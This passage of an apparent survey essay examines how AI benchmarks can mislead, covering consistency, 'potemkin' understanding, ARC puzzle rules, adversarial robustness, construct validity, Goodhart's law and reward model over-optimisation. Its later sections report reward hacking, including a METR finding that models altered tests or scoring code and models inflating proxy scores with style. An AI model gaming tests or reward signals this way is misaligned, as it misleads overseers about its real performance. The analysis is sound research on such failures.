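A more optimistic view is that brittleness goes away by itself as models get better at a task. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, which ranged from judging film reviews to graduate-level science. They asked each model every question in 24 ways, combining two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of random noise and two settings for the randomness of the output. They counted a model as consistent on a question if it gave the same answer all 24 times, even if that answer was wrong. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. They conclude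 that robustness comes with mastery of a task, and that researchers may need to pay less attention to measuring it separately.

Some of this relationship between accuracy and consistency is arithmetic. If a model knows the answers to a share k of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. Its consistency is almost exactly k, since 24 guesses will practically never all agree. For k = 30%, 60% and 90%, accuracy is 47.5%, 70% and 92.5%, and consistency is 30%, 60% and 90%. These points lie on a straight line, so accuracy explains 100% of the variance in consistency, because both depend only on how many of the questions the model knows.

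Accuracy does not completely determine consistency, however. One wrong answer can spoil the consistency of at most one question, so with 24 attempts per question:

consistency ≥ 1 − 24 × (1 − accuracy)

Consistency must be at least 76% at 99% accuracy and at least 28% at 97% accuracy. Below about 95.8% accuracy, there is no minimum. The models were 95–97% accurate on the film reviews and consistent on 81–94% of them, far more than the formula requires.

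Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare their results with a baseline in which every attempt succeeds or fails independently. For the film reviews, the baseline consistency is only 33–54%. Beating it is weaker evidence than it seems, since a model could do so just because some reviews are harder than others. Errors tend to cluster on particular questions, as they do in *Humanity's First Exam*.

The 92.4% also comes from pooling easy and hard datasets, whose average accuracies range from 45% to 97%. The figure is much less helpful for choosing between two models with the same score. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, two versions of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS model had almost equal accuracy, but the larger was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. The straight lines that relate accuracy on old and new image test sets have the same limitation.

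In another benchmark that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues analysed, Llama 3.1 8B was the weakest of 14 models at questions about financial tables but also the most "robust", scoring 4% for performance and 63% for robustness. That benchmark measures robustness by how little a model's score on each question varies, so a model that is nearly always wrong gets a high robustness score.

A modest version of the claim fits the other evidence. The better models in Golsefid's study withstand rewording, and the ranking in *Humanity's First Exam* is nearly the same for single attempts as for 16. But Ashury-Tahan and colleagues go further and say that models are already reliable on older, easier tasks and suitable for deployment. Even on film reviews, the easiest of their six datasets, the models changed their answer at least once on 6–19% of reviews. The changes to the prompt were as trivial as tabs in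 place of spaces or 70 random characters at each end, though whether this inconsistency matters depends on the use.

A model that does well on a benchmark may also do worse on longer problems of the same kind. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, gave open models logic puzzles made of rules such as "either Ann is on the red team or Bob is on the blue team". In one series, the rules always contradicted each other, and the model had to recognize this. Qwen3-Next was right about every puzzle with 5 rules and 76.7% of those with 100. A GPT-OSS model's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 40%. People would also make more mistakes on long puzzles, which take more steps, but scores on the short ones would not have predicted how far each model's accuracy fell.

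Consistency also covers only half of the working definition of understanding. In Golsefid's study, o4-mini was at least 96% accurate when a problem changed only in wording, noise, formatting or irrelevant text, but it rarely detected an impossible premise. If it gave the same number for an impossible problem 24 times, it would score as perfectly consistent on Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' measure.

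## Comparing models' use of concepts with people's

People usually infer understanding from a few right answers. A student who can explain that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables can normally also recognise a haiku and write one, so a teacher seldom tests all three. Inferring understanding from a language model's exam score assumes that these abilities also occur together in the model.

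### Exams designed for people

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams can test people's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question can expose the mistake.

They define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every relevant statement or example as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*, and F is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a minimal set S of questions that a person can answer correctly only by having the correct interpretation:

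if f is in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Suppose a concept involves ten yes-or-no questions, which allow 2^10 = 1,024 possible interpretations. People might hold only three of them, so two questions could be enough to pick out the right one. A model that answers the same two questions correctly could still have any of 2^8 = 256 interpretations if nothing restricts it to the human ones.

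Mancoridis and colleagues call it "potemkin understanding" when a model answers the keystone questions correctly but gets other uses of the concept wrong. A test made for people is therefore valid for a model only if it exposes the model's misunderstandings, which it may not do if they differ from people's. The score still predicts results on similar questions, but it may not support the other conclusions people draw from an exam result.

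To look for potemkins, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They first asked each model to define a concept, which served as the keystone, and then to classify examples of it, write new ones and edit existing ones. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but wrote lines that did not follow it. When asked whether the words rhymed, it said they did not.

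The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The potemkin rate is the share of questions about using a concept that a model gets wrong after defining it correctly. It averaged 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for writing and 0.40 for editing. The classifying figure is double the error rate, because the researchers scaled yes-or-no questions so that guessing would score 1. The models misclassified about 27.5% of the examples, so they made fewer errors in classifying than in writing or editing.

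Since nearly all the definitions were correct, the potemkin rate is almost the same as the ordinary error rate on the other tasks. It shows that these models were much better at defining concepts than at applying them. There is little evidence on whether people show the same gap. Mancoridis and colleagues answer the objection that the tasks may be too hard with examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, rather than with people's scores. The rhyme example is convincing. But some of the psychology examples were Reddit posts labelled by behavioural scientists, and plenty of people who can define the sunk cost fallacy might disagree with an expert about whether a post commits it.

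Another objection is that a single correct definition is weak evidence of understanding, since a teacher would also want to see a student apply a formula a few times. The researchers simulated this by also requiring models to classify some examples correctly. Models that passed this longer test did only modestly better on further questions.

A second, automated procedure needs no human labels. When a model answers a benchmark question correctly, it then writes five related questions, answers them, and grades each answer in a separate conversation. If it rejects an answer it meant to be correct, it has made a mistake in either the answer or the grading. The model also grades answers that it wrote to be slightly wrong, so it can't do well by approving everything. On average, about 31% of the grades were not the expected ones, which the researchers again doubled to get a rate of 0.62. They call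 this rate a lower bound because the procedure misses wrong answers that the model approves.

They also measured incoherence by having models write an example of a concept and later judge whether it was one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were the most incoherent of nine models, with doubled rates of 0.61 and 0.64, yet they had two of the three lowest potemkin rates on the automated test. Gemini 2.0 Flash had an incoherence of 0.09 and the highest potemkin rate, 0.86. If both procedures measured the same lack of understanding, they should rank the models in a similar order. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates are out of date for the models in *Humanity's First Exam*.

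### The rule behind a right answer

A model can also reach a right answer by a route that the test's designers did not intend. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), a group led by Melanie Mitchell at the Santa Fe Institute, looked for this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used 480 abstract reasoning puzzles from ConceptARC, a simpler set in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

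OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles when it received the grids as text, and people, who saw pictures, solved 73%. The researchers also asked for the rule in words and sorted the rules by hand into intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, and wrong. With programming tools, o3 solved 75.6%, and about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's.

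In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row. The text version represents each colour by an arbitrary digit, and Claude Sonnet 4 treated these digits as quantities. It looked for the least frequent values and returned the second smallest. This happened to be the right answer, so it receives full credit when only accuracy is scored.

The gap between 27% and 7% is less certain than it looks. About 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers were too unclear to classify. If all of those were unintended, the human figure would be 26%. People also couldn't use the digits as a shortcut, because they saw only colours. A model's stated rule may not be how it found its answer, although the rule and the answer matched in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked. An unintended rule that fits every example isn't a mistake, but it may stop working on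 the next grid.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested more grids per rule in *ConceptARC at Scale*. They wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best open model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids on average, but every model solved all ten grids in less than 24% of the puzzles. If errors fell at random, a model with a 63.5% average would solve all ten grids in about 1% of the puzzles (0.635^10). If it either had the rule for a puzzle or lacked it, the figure would be 63.5%. The result lies in between, which suggests that models often have a rule that works on some grids and fails on others. Some of the failures may be slips in carrying out a correct rule, since one wrong square makes a whole grid wrong.

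Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal values. Puzzles with the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, produced similar values, even when they belonged to different concepts. Sharing one of the 16 concepts had a weaker effect on the values, although a person who labelled the puzzles recognised the intended concept 96.75% of the time. The models evidently group the puzzles differently from the designers, but that is not in itself a failure to understand them.

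Standard ARC scoring tests only whether a solver can apply the rule to a new grid. *PotARCin* (2026), a benchmark inspired by the potemkin framework, tests a solver's grasp of each rule in five ways. A model that passes each test 90% of the time will pass all five only 59% of the time if its errors are independent, even if it has no trouble switching between kinds of test. The benchmark therefore includes a comparison with the same number of questions of a single kind.

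### Robust accuracy as a proxy

Robust accuracy corrects one weakness of test accuracy, but it is also a proxy. Training for it can make a classifier less sensitive to the details that define a class. The clearest evidence is an experiment on handwritten digits by Tramèr and colleagues, which produced the altered 3 mentioned earlier that people read as a 5.

They made such images both by hand and with a program that looks for the most similar digit of another class. Forty people then labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 of the pixel range, the program succeeded on 37 of 100 digits and hand editing on 44 of 50. No classifier was used to choose the images, so the selection doesn't favour one model over another.

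On the program's successful images, an ordinary network gave the new label 51% of the time, while five robust models did so only 8% to 27%. The researchers also trained a series of networks to resist larger and larger changes, and found that the more robust a network was by the standard measure, the less often it agreed with people about the altered digits. The model with a mathematical guarantee kept the original label on 96 of the program's 100 images, as expected from that guarantee, but agreed with people on only 63%.

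It may seem odd that such a model can still do well on the ordinary test. Tramèr and colleagues explain it with an artificial dataset. The true class z is +1 or −1, and two features matter:

x₁ = z/2, which defines the class

x₂ = z with probability 1 − α/2, and −z otherwise

In the real world, x₂ is almost unrelated to the class, but in the cleaned-up dataset α is small, so x₂ nearly always matches the class. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.99 cannot reverse the sign of x₂, which is always +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only x₂ therefore has a robust accuracy of 1 − α/2, or 99% if α = 0.02. But a change of just over 0.5 can reverse the sign of x₁, which changes the true class without changing this classifier's prediction. The researchers suggest that the number of bright pixels in MNIST is like x₂. It predicts 8s fairly well in that dataset and is hard to change, though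 it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

Training on rotated and shifted digits made the robust networks agree with people more often, but they still did worse than the ordinary network.

The allowance of 0.4 is much larger than those used for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite a change that makes a cat look like a patterned shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class, but it requires an allowance of 16 out of 255, four times the usual limit for ImageNet. The experiment is strong evidence that robust accuracy can reward the wrong behaviour when the allowance is too large, but it only suggests that this could happen for photographs within the usual limits.

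### Images that divide robust classifiers

Robust accuracy does not constrain how a classifier labels images changed by more than the allowed perturbation. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, by Itay Reznik and colleagues, examines where robust classifiers draw the line between classes beyond that limit, using images on which two of them disagree. Earlier work made such images by adjusting pixels directly, but when both classifiers were robust, the images often did not look like anything recognizable, so people's judgments of them were not very informative.

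The new study searched among the outputs of an image generator instead, which kept the pictures object-like. For two classifiers f and g and two classes A and B, the search looked for an image x that minimises:

−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x)

Here f(A | x) is the probability that classifier f gives to class A. The sum is close to zero only if f gives A a high probability and g gives B a high probability. The search needs only the classifiers' outputs, not their gradients. It proposes 22 candidates at a time and shifts towards the ones that score best.

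The researchers chose four ImageNet classifiers with high robust accuracy, which form six pairs, and eight classes, including lion, race car and container ship. There are 56 ways to assign two different classes to a pair of classifiers. With three images for each assignment, the set has 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images. Sixty participants each judged 168 of them, choosing between the two classes and rating their confidence. Ten people saw each image.

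The four classifiers' labels matched individual participants' choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The majority choice of the other participants matched 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so people mostly saw the same things in the images.

The first of these figures results largely from how the images were chosen. Each image was selected because two classifiers disagreed about it, so every choice a participant makes agrees with exactly one of them. If people agree with one classifier on 60% of a pair's images, they agree with the other on 40%. Each classifier belongs to three of the six pairs, so the four agreement rates have to average 50% however good the classifiers are. Even four classifiers that agreed with people on about 999 of every 1,000 photographs would average 50% on images selected this way.

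The selection does not force each rate to be near 50%, though. Reznik and colleagues simulated a case in which one of the four classifiers judged the images as people do. It would have scored 85.5% to 87.9%, leaving the other three with an average of about 38%. The nearly equal rates are therefore evidence that none of the four is much closer to people than the others.

A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making or selecting the images. On average, they agreed with an individual participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, a difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). Guessing would give 50%, so these classifiers get a little over half of the way from guessing to the rate at which participants agree with each other.

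Even this comparison uses strange images that the search had pushed towards two classes at once, so it does not estimate how often robust classifiers and people disagree about ordinary photographs. Classifiers similar to the original four may also have the same weaknesses. Among the 17 models, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree more closely with people, but a moderate relationship could easily go undetected in so small a sample. The study also compared robust classifiers only with each other. In earlier experiments with simpler images, when a robust and an ordinary classifier disagreed, people tended to agree with the robust one, so adversarial training may still bring classifiers closer to people.

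### Performance and competence

People also make mistakes on altered images under some conditions. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people photographs for about a fifteenth of a second each. The researchers had altered some of the photographs to fool ten neural networks at once, after adding to each network a layer that imitates the uneven sharpness of human vision.

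Participants chose between two classes, such as cat and dog, and made more errors on the altered pictures than on the originals. To check that the added patterns were not just spoiling the image, the researchers also turned each pattern upside down before adding it to the same picture. These versions caused fewer errors. The researchers also showed pictures of neither class, such as an aeroplane altered to make the networks classify it as a dog. When forced to choose between cat and dog, people picked the targeted class significantly more than half the time.

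The changes measured 32 steps out of 255, or 40 in the pictures of neither class, which is at least four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10 and large enough for people to see. People with unlimited time generally still gave the right label. An ordinary network is affected much more severely, because it fails on changes nobody can see, however long it has. But the comparison is also uneven, because researchers can calculate a network's weak spots from its internal numbers and no one can do that for a brain. Elsayed and colleagues point out that people with unlimited time might be more robust than networks, or might only be vulnerable to different changes.

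Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is what someone does on a test, from competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. Someone can have the ability and still fail the test because of time pressure, poor eyesight or an awkward answer format. For example, a person who sees a cat for a fifteenth of a second and mistakes it for a dog still has the concept of a cat. The psychologist Chaz Firestone is among those who have argued for applying the distinction to comparisons between people and machines.

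In the ARC study, when Beger and colleagues gave AI models pictures of the grids instead of text, o3 produced the right output for only 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 5.8% and 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could not carry out a rule they had correctly described. Accuracy on the picture puzzles therefore understated the models' grasp of the rules, although it had overstated it when the puzzles came as text.

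The distinction also raises a problem for the potemkin framework. By its formal definition, one wrong answer outside the keystone is enough to show that a model has the wrong interpretation. A poet who miscounts the syllables of one haiku would fail by the same standard, but most people would call that a slip. To compare models and people fairly, researchers have to excuse slips in both or in neither. Excusing them is only reasonable with independent evidence of the competence, like o3's correctly stated rules, because otherwise any failure could be explained away.

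### Whether benchmarks measure what they name

In psychology, a test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well the makers of language-model benchmarks establish construct validity. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences and selected 445 that introduced a benchmark. A team of 29 experts then answered a fixed list of questions about each.

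They found that 78.2% of the papers defined the ability they set out to test, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Counting the papers that gave no definition, about 59% of the benchmarks had no agreed account of what they measured. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 32.4% compared models with people. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and these matter more as top scores get closer together. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 no longer separated the best models well.

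Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics contest that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score is a poor guide to how the model handles larger numbers. The researchers recommend defining the ability first, testing its parts separately, and sampling questions deliberately instead of using whatever data is available.

The review depends on judgement. When two experts assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Branford and Kraft (2026) conclude in *The Benchmark Trap* that the lack of evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". That goes too far, because a test whose paper reports no evidence of validity is unverified but may still be valid.

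One way to check whether a benchmark measures the ability it is meant to measure is to see whether other tests of that ability rank models in the same order. Psychologists call this convergent validity. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built *BenchBrowser*, a search tool that finds questions on a given topic across more than 20 collections of benchmarks. In one comparison, models that ranked highest on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism ranked near the bottom at completing passages on the same subject. The two incompatible rankings in the potemkin study are a similar reason for caution. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tests 56 benchmarks for convergent validity and also for discriminant validity, which requires tests of different abilities to give different results.

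Another check is to change the questions. As in the working definition of understanding, the score should stay the same when irrelevant details change and move when the relevant ones do. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe in *Auditing the Audit* how their own attempt at this went wrong, with two small open models and five safety benchmarks. They summarised each result as a ratio:

ratio = effect of relevant changes / largest effect of irrelevant changes

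The ratio divides how much relevant changes move a score by how much irrelevant ones do, with a minimum denominator of 0.01 to avoid dividing by zero. A high ratio is supposed to mean that the model responds to what matters. But on two benchmarks, a change to the answer labels never reached the text that the scoring program used, so the "altered" questions were identical to the originals and the models looked perfectly stable. If relevant changes move a score by 0.10 and irrelevant ones really move it by 0.08, the ratio is 1.25. If a bug hides every irrelevant change, the ratio becomes 0.10 / 0.01 = 10, and readers can't detect the error from the published figure.

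In another case, a program that picked out the models' answers could read only 44% of them and counted the rest as wrong. While fixing the first bug, the team introduced another that also made the measured effects exactly zero. They noticed it only by inspecting the raw outputs.

Li and colleagues could not have classified any of their ten results as confirmed, because they had not yet implemented two of their six quality checks. Their study shows that these errors can happen, but not how common they are in other audits. One of the problems would remain even if the software worked perfectly. BBQ, a test of social bias, changes details such as the group a person belongs to, and a fair model should give the same answer each time. The audit had classed those details as relevant, so a fair model gets a low ratio, as any model would if the benchmark were broken.

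## What happens when a proxy is optimised

A benchmark score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is harder to measure. A proxy that works well while people only observe it can work badly once they try to raise it. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote, in an article on monetary policy, that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

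The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar remark about school tests in 1976. He thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators of what pupils know when teachers taught normally and aimed at general competence. But once the scores become the goal of teaching, he wrote, they lose that value and distort the teaching.

Strathern's wording is too strong if taken literally. Developers competed for ImageNet accuracy for years, and it remained a good predictor of which models would do better on new photographs. Whether a proxy fails depends on how people optimise it and on what originally connected it to the goal.

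### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which optimisation can separate a proxy from its goal. They call the simplest "regressional": anyone who selects for a high score also selects for luck. Suppose that the proxy is the goal plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected goal value for a proxy score of x:

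expected goal = x × Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(noise))

If the goal and the noise have equal variance, the fraction is one half, so a proxy score of 3 implies an expected goal value of 1.5, and the rest is noise. A higher score still implies a higher expected goal value, so this mechanism makes the gain smaller than the score suggests but doesn't make the outcome worse.

When a developer picks the best of many classifiers by test accuracy, part of the winner's lead is luck. A score of 95% on 10,000 pictures has a standard error of about 0.22 points. If the classifiers' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point, the fraction of a lead that reflects true accuracy is 1 / (1 + 0.05) = 0.95, so a model that scores 2 points above average is probably about 1.9 points better. If the standard deviation is only 0.22 points, that fraction falls to half.

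"Extremal" failures occur when selection pushes the proxy beyond the range in which people observed its relationship to the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to extrapolating a curve instead of interpolating it. For example, image classifiers should resist invisible pixel changes, but the digit classifiers that Tramèr and colleagues trained to resist very large changes also ignored changes that turned a 3 into a 5.

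In the "causal" case, raising the proxy does not advance the goal, even though the two were previously correlated. Yang and colleagues deliberately included the CIFAR-10 test images in their network's training data, so it scored 100% on the test, but this did not make it perfect on new images.

The "adversarial" mechanism needs a second party with its own aims. The textbook chapter *Robustness* gives the example of Hanoi, where people who were paid for rat tails cut off the tails, and the number of rats grew. The copyright filter that Gilmer and colleagues discuss is a classifier with the same problem, since people can crop a video until the filter misses it. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this mechanism the closest to Campbell's remark.

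### Which account fits fragile classifiers

A classifier could end up accurate but fragile in three ways. Test accuracy may never have measured robustness. It may have correlated with robustness until selection for accuracy weakened the correlation. Or someone may have gamed the test.

Gaming is the least plausible of these as a general explanation. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists the usual ways benchmarks are gamed: training on public data that contains the test questions, reporting results selectively and tuning a model to please its raters. These methods inflate the accuracy figure itself, but the accuracy of the fragile image classifiers is mostly genuine, since they keep their ranking on fresh photographs. The Kaggle competitions also showed little overfitting.

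Arguably, test accuracy never measured robustness, so optimising it did not break a correlation between the two. Szegedy and colleagues found misclassified inputs close to correctly classified ones in every network they studied, and Goodfellow and colleagues found them in logistic regression. Daniely and Mehalel proved that a broad class of networks is fragile even with random weights, before any training. Ordinary networks have a robust accuracy close to zero in the standard test, so training for accuracy had almost no worst-case robustness to destroy.

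Training selects any feature that raises the score, including non-robust ones, and this can remove robustness the model already had. Nakkiran trained a network to tell black pictures from white ones, and it lost its robustness as training went on. On an artificial dataset built by Tsipras and colleagues, a model cannot gain the last few points of test accuracy and also have high robust accuracy. Developers also select among finished models, and if they choose by test accuracy, they eliminate the robust ones, which tend to score lower.

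For ordinary photograph classifiers, the first account fits better. High scores looked reassuring because a person who can name the objects in thousands of photographs will not change an answer when invisible noise is added, but nobody had established that this was true of networks. Selection for accuracy then explains why later improvements in the score did not make networks more robust.

If heavy optimisation had broken a good proxy, a developer could recover robustness by optimising less, as Nakkiran did when he stopped training early. But if the proxy never measured robustness, a less accurate network of the same kind will probably be fragile too, and the developer has to measure robustness directly.

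### Proxies that leave out part of the goal

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved that optimising an incomplete proxy can do unlimited damage under certain conditions. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world. For a video site, these might be advertising revenue, engagement quality, video diversity and community well-being. The person's utility increases with every attribute, but resources are limited, so at some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. A machine maximises a proxy that covers only some of these attributes.

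The theorem has two main assumptions. First, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with a utility of at least u must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Second, the lowest possible value of at least one omitted attribute must be low enough. Under these assumptions, for any u, fully optimising the proxy eventually leaves the person with a utility of u or less. Without compactness, this guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

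A small example meets the conditions. Let a be revenue and b be well-being, with

utility = −e^(−a) − e^(−b), and a + b ≤ 0

The site starts at a = −1 and b = 1, where utility is −3.1. Optimising revenue alone first raises utility to −2 at a = b = 0. Utility then falls back to −3.1 at a = 1 and b = −1, to −20 at a = 3, and to −148 at a = 5. But if well-being cannot drop below −1, utility falls no lower than −3.1, which is why the theorem needs well-being to have a low enough minimum.

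The theorem does not imply that training for accuracy must sacrifice robustness, even though test accuracy seems to omit it. For that to follow, the two would have to compete for a limited resource, and Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on the standard datasets. Any loss of robustness would also be limited, because robust accuracy can't fall below 0%.

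### An experiment with learned reward models

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured what happens as a proxy is optimised more strongly. Chatbot developers want answers that people like, but asking people to judge every answer is expensive. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and optimise the chatbot for the reward model's score.

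To track the true score cheaply, the researchers replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these choices. They then used two methods to optimise a language model against each proxy, and recorded the proxy and gold scores. Best-of-n generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights to raise the proxy score.

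They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from that of the original model. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Two curves fitted the true score, measured from the original model's average:

best-of-n: true score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (α − β × ln d)

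The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. In both cases the true score rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 148 answers. The gain is gone at d = 4, or about 24 million answers. The researchers proposed this formula from experiments with n up to 1,000, then confirmed it with n up to 60,000.

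Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in the true score mainly to the extremal mechanism. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, and optimisation then produces answers far beyond the lengths at which longer was better. Normally distributed noise can't explain the decline, because under the regressional formula the true score rises whenever the proxy score does. Larger reward models and more training data raised the true score. Optimising a larger language model hardly changed the gap between the proxy and true scores.

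The experiment used models that are small by today's standards, and the gold model leaves out errors in people's own judgement. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might break down once models could. Some models can now do this. In 2025, the independent evaluator METR reported that some recent models, when given software tasks, had altered the tests or the scoring code.

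### Reward models and adversarial examples

Optimising against a reward model resembles the search for adversarial examples. An image attack holds a classifier fixed and looks for the allowed change that raises its loss most. Optimising a language model π holds the reward model r fixed and looks for the answers it scores highest, often within a limit K on the divergence:

maximise over π: average of r(answer), with KL divergence ≤ K

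Both searches can find inputs on which a learned model is badly wrong. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) studied reward models that grade each step of a solution. Language models trained on these grades earned nearly perfect scores while their accuracy stagnated, and part of the increase in scores came from changes in style.

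John_Maxwell thinks that attacking an image classifier only superficially resembles optimising a proxy. An attacker is looking for an error, while a system that optimises a proxy searches only for a high score, and the input it finds may be good. He suggested measuring progress on Goodhart's law with a different contest. A program would receive noisy examples of a hidden function's values, then either guess where the function is highest, losing points according to how far its guess falls short, or decline to guess.

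His distinction helps explain why the true score rises at first in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Good answers also get high scores, so moderate optimisation finds many of them, whereas a successful image attack by definition finds an error. Methods from image attacks can still be applied to reward models. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains a language model to write answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores poorly, then uses them as adversarial training examples.

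### When over-optimisation sets in

Whether optimising a proxy is harmful depends partly on how often the proxy's error takes extreme values. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves this for errors that are independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the analysis to errors that depend on the goal.

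If the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for higher proxy scores keeps raising the goal. The correlation between proxy and goal among the selected cases shrinks towards zero, but this does no harm, so Majka and El-Mhamdi call the effect "benign". But if huge errors are much more common than huge goal values, an extreme score is more likely to come from an error. In one of their examples, large errors also tend to occur where the goal is low. The goal averages 1 without selection but, with one choice of constants, only about 0.003 among cases with proxy scores above 20.

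*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which the true score changes direction at most once as best-of-n gets stronger. Under these conditions, the score can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed is therefore common but not inevitable. The paper also offers a method for stopping at the peak, but it requires the true scores of a sample of answers.

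More data makes more optimisation worthwhile, though only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simplified model that the best achievable gain grows roughly like this:

gain ∝ √(min(ln M, K))

Raising the limit on the KL divergence, K, beyond about ln M, where M is the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data, brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. If the gain is exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. Experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters fitted this pattern closely and ruled out growth in proportion to M or √M, but growth in proportion to ln M fitted almost as well.

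*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents a theorem that maximising a proxy containing limited information about the goal leads to catastrophe when the system is sufficiently capable. The paper also finds that a suitable proxy still improves on the starting point if the system's capabilities are constrained enough.

Limiting the divergence does not always prevent harm. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained to answer legal questions. Between training steps 15 and 45, its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The measured divergence was still below 0.01. By the end of training, the answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a larger set of 320 questions, 141 answers had gone from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The proxy evidently rewarded the wrong things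 from early on, so stopping sooner would have preserved little benefit.

### Remedies and their limits

The most obvious repair is to add a second measure. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trained a model to name the emotions in a recording, using a score that ignored synonyms. Listing more words made a match more likely and carried no penalty, so the model produced long lists. The researchers then added a penalty for length. One version multiplies the reward by the number of words in the correct answer divided by the number in the model's answer, so listing six words when the correct answer has three halves the reward. This removes the incentive to write long lists, but the penalty is also a proxy, since a short list can be wrong or unhelpful.

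Averaging several measures helps only if they make different errors. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) cites findings that reward models with the same pretraining make correlated errors, so they can all give the same bad answer a high score. The paper's remedy is to check some answers against the gold score during training, and frequent checks reduced the exploitation. In real use, such checks would need people or some other trusted source of judgement.

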